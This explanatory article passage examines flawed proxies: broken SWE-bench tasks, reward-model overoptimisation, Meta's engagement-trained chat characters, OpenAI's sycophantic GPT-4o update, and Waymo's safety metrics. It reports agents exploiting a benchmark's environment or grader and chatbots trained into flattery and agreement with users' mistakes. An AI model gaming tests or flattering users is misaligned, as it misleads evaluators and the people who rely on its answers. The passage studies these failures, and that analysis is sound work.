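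Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher who reviewed their summaries judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% reflects these two counts, which are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks.

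Some tests were too strict or checked unstated requirements, as in Verified, and some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. This time, other tests also checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, or about 69.

The 80.3% score amounts to 587 solved tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound. Fable 5 must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the researcher's count. Tests that are too easy can explain many of these passes, but not all of them on the engineers' figures. For the rest, the model must have guessed or known what the tests checked for.

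### What developers use now

Both benchmarks are still used. Epoch AI publishes results for Verified but labels it "Flawed", and had earlier estimated its error rate at 5% to 10%. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a new model, includes a score on Pro. The model's developers had changed the test environment so that agents couldn't find the answers in the project history.

Anthropic has moved away from SWE-bench more gradually. In June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 covered Verified and Pro alongside newer tests. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, has no SWE-bench score. For coding, it lists FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and FrontierSWE v2, where they scored 69.9% and 65.5%. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. According to Anthropic, it tests whether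 models can solve hard tasks while meeting the standards of high-quality production code, which is much closer to what METR's maintainers judged.

Other new tests require far more work. In May 2026, the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which requires models to write whole programs from scratch. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and an average attempt uses 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When it came out in June, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Each task is worth 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Its designers reviewed the tests for loopholes before release, but agents still tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of attempts.

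Companies also report scores on private benchmarks, which keep the questions out of rivals' training data. Outsiders can't check these tests. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE", an internal test, but did not disclose how it had chosen or vetted the tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from internal tests, come with a record of what reviewers found, which unstated details the tests require and how the developers checked for leaks. The developer would also report a separate score for any tasks that are cleaner than the rest. OpenAI could do this for Verified by publishing its labels for the 138 tasks it audited.

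## Meta and OpenAI: training chatbots on users' approval

A program can test whether code works but not whether a joke is funny or a reply is kind, so companies that train chatbots for conversation rely on people's reactions. People can't judge the millions of answers that a chatbot writes during training, so the companies train a reward model to predict those reactions and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

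### From pairs of answers to a score

Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model is a language model that reads an answer and outputs a single number, r. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as Chatbot Arena's ratings do, but on a different scale and with a score for each answer instead of a rating for each chatbot:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

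The loss is again the negative logarithm of a probability, here the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Lowering the loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down.

Developers can then use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and the training program changes the chatbot itself. It usually also applies a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, so training maximises

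average score − D/β

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new chatbot and the original. It is the average, over the new chatbot's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A larger β weakens the penalty and so increases the optimisation pressure. Best-of-n sampling also shifts the answers, by a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.2 for the best of two answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

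### Quality rises, then falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far this optimisation can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgments for their study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

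The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of D, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how fast the gain wears off. Both differ between methods and reward models. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers worked out this formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

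Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but training on four times as many did. The KL penalty didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the original chatbot, and worked much like stopping the training early.

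The formula also suggests why developers should collect new comparisons during training. If they cover the same total distance in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by b × d × ln k. Four stages add 1.4bd and eight add 2.1bd, so each extra stage helps less. This assumes that a and b stay the same across stages, which the researchers did not test. The experiment also leaves out human raters' errors, such as choosing an answer that only looks right, because its gold model is a program.

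### What later studies found

The same rise and fall occurs with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it when the reward came from rubrics (lists of grading criteria). On a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Fresh feedback helps, but each new round brings a smaller gain, according to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

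A flawed reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation selects.

How much optimisation a given amount of data can support was unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

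√(min(ln M, D))

where M is the number of comparisons. Once D is larger than ln M, more optimisation can't raise this limit, and developers need more comparisons. Even those help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gain clearly grew far more slowly than the data. Aouad and colleagues selected among answers that a chatbot had already written, and have yet to test their formula with human raters or by training a chatbot.

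### Meta's chat characters

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of this kind of training in a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

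Meta's goal was engagement. The company could measure engagement in an experiment, but a training program couldn't work out from the result how to adjust each of the model's 70 billion parameters. Meta therefore used reward models as a proxy for engagement during training.

Each cycle began with conversations from the latest version. The team removed private and unsafe material and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The team then filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emoji, so that the reward models would be less likely to reward these instead of quality. It retrained the reward models on the new comparisons, used the models to select good replies as examples for the next version, and trained that version further with reinforcement learning.

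On pairs where three annotators all agreed, the resulting reward models chose the same reply as the annotators about 71% to 73% of the time, up from 67% before this training. They went out of date quickly. One whose training data ended in September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch, but on only 57.2% of pairs from October's batch. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character, its agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the rate expected by chance.

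Candidate models that passed Meta's offline tests went into an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The new and old versions typically each received 10% of traffic for seven days. Because users are assigned at random, the groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in their behaviour must come from the model.

Meta compared two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of test periods in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once, though Meta doesn't disclose whether it counts messages, minutes or something else. Depth can mislead because it leaves out users who never engaged, so a version that attracts many casual users can lower the average even if nobody engages less than before.

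Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. V11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and V14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the increase came from new features, such as a picture generator that added 1.7% to breadth in V9. Fresh feedback also helped. In a separate A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth than one trained on older prompts.

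### The failure of V12

V12 was the exception, with breadth up by only 0.05% and depth down by 2.9%. Since breadth barely changed, an influx of casual users is unlikely to explain the fall in depth.

The offline tests had contained a warning. In them, Meta's reward models compare the new and old versions' replies to the same prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward models prefer the new version. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. V12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from people such as Meta's researchers and contractors.

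Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. This resembles the decline that Gao and colleagues found, with real users' behaviour in place of the gold score. However, one failed version isn't enough to establish the cause. Meta thinks part of the problem was that V12 used far more emoji than earlier versions, but so did the very successful V11.

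Meta now tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and treats a large gap between the two win rates as another warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is based on one failure, so the exact number is only a rule of thumb. The gap is probably the more useful sign, because a version that was really much better should have done well on both kinds of traffic.

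Correcting the reward model isn't always enough to remove a bad habit. In another experiment, Meta deleted all emoji from replies before scoring them, so that emoji couldn't earn reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that the model was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

### Why Meta avoided training directly on thumbs-ups

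Meta also had feedback from users, who could react to a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It trained models to predict these reactions using the same loss as a spam filter, with each reply labeled yes or no for whether the user had reacted. Unlike two replies in a comparison, these single replies don't share the same conversation, so anything that makes people press the button more often can look like quality.

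Nie and colleagues found four biases of this kind. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters often say flattering things or wish them good night, so the model favoured flattery. The share of positive reactions varied between activities such as romantic role play and making pictures, so the model could predict reactions by recognising the activity. Finally, the model relied too much on the mood of earlier messages instead of the quality of the latest reply.

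Because of these biases and the failure of V12, Meta doesn't use predicted reactions as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would keep changing the model to produce more replies that exploit the biases. It uses only two of the predictions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user will continue within ten minutes, as extra scores when it selects example replies. A biased score does less damage there because it only affects which of the model's existing replies are selected.

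### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and that each signal's weight affects the model's behavior. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, for example by flattering them or agreeing with their mistakes.

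Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer half a point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up signal scores the flattering answer one point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs-up signal has 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and training starts to make the model more flattering.

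Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model did well on most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the testers' unease and chose to launch.

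The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

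On 2 May, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even minor updates.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes ChatGPT's flattery to a training and evaluation error. Some people had suspected that OpenAI made it flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction. Lambert says the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies have more urgent concerns than keeping users hooked, and points out that longer use also raises OpenAI's costs. This defence rests partly on private conversations that outsiders can't check. OpenAI could still have rewarded flattery unintentionally. Its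 A/B tests include usage patterns among their measures, so if people used a flattering model more, that could have counted in the model's favour.

### How approval can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when this kind of training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They consider prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. Ideal training with the KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

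Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the chatbot agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 2. If corrections scored one point higher instead, agreement would fall to 8% with β = 1. If the original chatbot never agreed with the mistake, this training could not make it agree, because it can only amplify answers that already have some chance of appearing. Real scores vary within each group, so even when corrections score higher on average, strong optimisation can increase agreement if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

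The reward model learns its preference from the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimisation, what counts is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A majority for agreement isn't always enough. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons with nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of comparisons with the tenth, which is especially convincing. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is

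0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

so the reward model would slightly favour correction.

The researchers had a chatbot write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a mistake, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the chatbot more sycophantic on these prompts as n increased, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models therefore usually scored corrections higher, but optimising against them would still reinforce agreement with a large minority of the mistakes.

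Raters may be more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts. A person who believes something false and asks about it will often prefer the answer that agrees. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 study, as saying that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture the same but have not tested it. In ChatGPT, thumbs-ups normally come from the person who wrote the prompt.

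### How strong is the bias?

Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak general preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of people's choices between answers. In data from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right in those cases.

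The bias was stronger than average in some kinds of conversation. When Chatbot Arena's visitors made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so its raters slightly preferred disagreement. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, which fits Schulman's suggestion. But the gap was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where paid workers judged as if they had written the requests. The three collections also differ in other ways, and none of them consists of thumbs-ups, so they can't show how biased OpenAI's new signal was.

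Even a weak bias can matter under enough pressure. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a 0.2-point lead for agreement when β = 5 has the same effect as a one-point lead when β = 1.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using feedback from written rules or other models instead of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that such feedback can also go wrong. They trained a small chatbot on the verdicts of AI graders told to value qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the chatbot agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the graders were told to value the opposite qualities.

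Some sycophancy comes from information about the user rather than from the reward. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse.

A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't tried it in training. This method requires a program that reliably detects such agreement. Otherwise the chatbot may learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as by leaving out an awkward fact.

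### Why only one A/B test found the problem

Meta trained V12 to raise a reward model's score, then ran an A/B test to measure how much people used it. The two measures gave conflicting results, so the A/B test revealed the failure. OpenAI used thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If users like flattery enough to reward it in the training data, they will probably reward it again in the test.

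Meta's A/B test worked because V12 failed at Meta's own goal. If a later version had flattered people into chatting more, the same test would have counted that as a success. None of the main response measures Nie and colleagues list tracks agreement with false beliefs. They report that positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% of replies over the 15 versions, and treat this as an improvement. It may well be one, but the measure doesn't distinguish encouragement from flattery.

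### Is engagement a good target?

Nie and colleagues argue that social chatbots need a different goal from assistants. People use Meta's characters for entertainment and companionship. These conversations have no correct answers to check against, and one that nobody wants to continue has arguably failed. Engagement also gives developers something to measure in randomised experiments, in a field where companies have published little about their methods.

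It also did not prevent other improvements. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. But some abilities got worse. V7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. Mathematical ability matters less for a fictional character than for an assistant.

Critics reply that people also bring chatbots their relationships and hard decisions, where a pleasing answer may not be a good one. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Neither a thumbs-up nor a seven-day A/B test is likely to detect this delay. Optimising for engagement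 can also penalise good advice. If a reply solves someone's problem and they stop chatting, a measure of whether they continue within ten minutes counts the reply as a failure.

Anderson and colleagues cite one study in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on them, and another in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but felt no better as a result. These studies concern flattery and advice, so they don't show that Meta's characters harm anyone. Meta reports no measure of its users' well-being. Its 18.2% gain in depth could reflect enjoyment, habit or loneliness, and an A/B test of engagement can't show which.

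Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising. For personal matters, they want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot should simply carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach. Days or weeks later, companies would ask volunteers whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal.

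Anderson and colleagues discuss several serious objections to this. A chatbot that pursues its users' well-being may become preachy or impose its developer's values, so they want users to be able to overrule it. Follow-up surveys are slow and raise privacy concerns, and the people who answer them may not be typical. A well-being score would also be a proxy, and a chatbot trained to raise it could learn to make people report progress they hadn't made. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the follow-ups only for evaluation at first, which would let developers check their A/B tests against a measure the chatbot hadn't been trained to improve.

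## Waymo: improving driverless cars from errors on the road

Waymo's engineers use errors on the road to improve the software that drives all of its taxis. The company, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. They give more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A driverless car's mistakes are easier to study than a chatbot's because the car records what its sensors detect, while a company may never find out that its chatbot gave someone bad advice. But a car's mistakes can injure people who never agreed to take part in a test.

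### From a takeover to a software update

Before Waymo runs cars without a driver in a new area, it tests them there with a trained operator behind the wheel. When the operator takes over, Waymo simulates what the car would have done next. The simulation, described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), starts from the car's position and speed at the moment of the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software, works out the car's path over the next few seconds, and checks whether that path crosses another road user's.

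An overlap doesn't always mean a crash would have happened. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over to keep moving. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind runs into it because it moves as it did in the recording. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo runs the scene again with a model of how people brake and swerve, including their reaction time.

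If the simulation reveals a fault, engineers use the scene to develop and test a fix. They also add the scene to a library for testing later versions of the software. In 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, mostly in 2019, Waymo's cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. Simulation found 29 more that would probably have happened if the operators hadn't taken over, which more than doubled the number of contacts engineers could learn from.

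A recording covers only one combination of speeds and distances, so engineers also create variations. They might make another car faster or move it closer, so that Waymo's car has to brake harder. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 such scenes that Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Test drivers staged many of them on a closed track, including one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a parked truck. Engineers built others entirely by computer because staging them would have been too dangerous or impractical.

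In all these scenes, another road user does something surprising. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. In each group of similar scenes, the software must have no more collisions than the model driver, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. Testing each group separately prevents an improvement with cars from hiding a decline with cyclists.

Engineers also run regression tests, which check whether a new version does worse than the last one at anything. One new version had more simulated collisions with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The old version had passed close by them, while the new one braked early and hard. Waymo's reviewers considered the new behavior more cautious, and the version still met the standard, so they made no further changes. They may well have been right to accept it despite the higher collision count.

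The library also had gaps. Before the launch, engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives, all of them cases where another road user had caused the danger. The library didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter. Almost half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Engineers added scenes to cover the missing cases.

Waymo also replays recordings of ordinary driving with new software, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company simulates millions of miles a day. When Waymo removes the operators from its cars in a new area, it starts small and expands gradually. Engineers are on call around the clock and can stop all or part of the fleet from operating.

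### Ranking companies by takeovers

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published the number of takeovers each company reported from its tests in the state, along with the miles its cars had driven. News outlets divided the miles by the takeovers and ranked the companies by the result. The rankings turned a useful record of errors into a score that companies had reasons to raise.

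The score was a weak measure of safety to begin with. Schwall and colleagues report that, in Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of takeovers would have ended without any contact even if the driver had not intervened. California's definition covered only certain safety-related takeovers, so companies had to judge which ones to report.

A company could improve its score by choosing easier roads. Suppose its operators take over once every 1,000 miles in a busy city centre and once every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it has 55 takeovers, or one about every 1,800 miles. If it drives 10,000 miles in the city and 90,000 in the suburb with the same software, it has 19, or one about every 5,300 miles, which almost triples its score.

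A company could also tell its operators to wait longer before taking over, which would raise its score but make testing more dangerous. A company confident enough to remove its operators has no takeovers to count, so its most advanced driving is left out of the comparison. The published counts leave out road difficulty and unreported takeovers, so they can't show how far companies acted on these incentives. Takeovers are still useful inside a company because engineers can examine each one.

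### How many miles are enough?

The most direct test of safety is to let the cars drive and count the deaths, but deaths are too rare for this to work quickly. If a car has a probability r of causing a death in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If this chance is 5% and no deaths have occurred, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

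*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

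Waymo's fleet is now much larger. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that rate, it could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 44 years. The formula also assumes that the driver never changes. Waymo keeps updating its software, so miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

Safety can be tested faster using less serious events, because they happen more often. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3/r is only about 4 million miles. But using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that injury and death rates fall together. Driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, so the usual ratio of injuries to deaths may not apply to them.

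Simulation is faster still, and it can test a new version before anyone rides in it. Its results depend on how realistic the simulated sensor data and road users are. Waymo checks this by repeating about 70 simulated scenes on a test track. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. These checks use soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so they don't directly test simulated crashes between vehicles. The scenes in the collision library aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate.

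A simulation's result also depends on the moment at which it starts. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. By the company's model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school at that hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

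### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on ordinary streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, its cars had about 182 such crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The count includes crashes that other people caused.

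The human figure comes from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure because federal researchers estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

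The gap is also too large for sampling error to explain, even for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these, and human drivers would have had 58. The 95% range for Waymo's count goes up only to about 9, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

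Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Companies like Waymo have to report even tiny bumps that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

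On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, which other companies don't have to publish. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

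*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that occur, which doesn't require mileage data. ("ADS" stands for automated driving system.) This method can't show how often the cars crash, but the paper finds its results consistent with Waymo's, which show especially large reductions in crashes at intersections and in crashes that involve no other vehicle.

Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study. It probably explains little of Waymo's result, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less common, and whether an airbag inflates depends much less on how many people are in the car.

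Critics cited by Infobae say the average human driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes distracted people and old cars without automatic emergency braking. In an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Modern equipment therefore explains little of the difference, which partly answers the critics. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

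Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets where they operate. But Phil Koopman, who specializes in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such totals can give too little weight to unusual situations and minor incidents. For example, the crash rate doesn't include cases where a car breaks a safety rule without hitting anyone.

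### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arms, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. In Austin, cameras on the buses had recorded many of the violations, and in one case a student was still crossing. None of the incidents was a collision, so they didn't appear in Waymo's crash figures.

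Waymo says it had updated its software by 17 November 2025 and that the update "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). In December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars. The recall was a formal record of a defect that Waymo had already tried to fix through software, rather than the usual request for owners to take their cars to a garage. Also in December, Waymo met the Austin school district to review data on the buses' light patterns.

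The violations continued after Waymo announced the recall, and the district's count rose from 19 to 23 by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined one from 12 January. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Better recognition of buses might have made the question unnecessary, but the immediate mistake was the worker's. Engineers who checked only the driving software would have missed part of the cause.

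Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week without trouble and are safer around them than human drivers. That could be true, but testing it would require the number of violations per bus encountered for both human drivers and Waymo's cars. The district's count shows only that the first fix was incomplete.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

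### Closed freeway lanes

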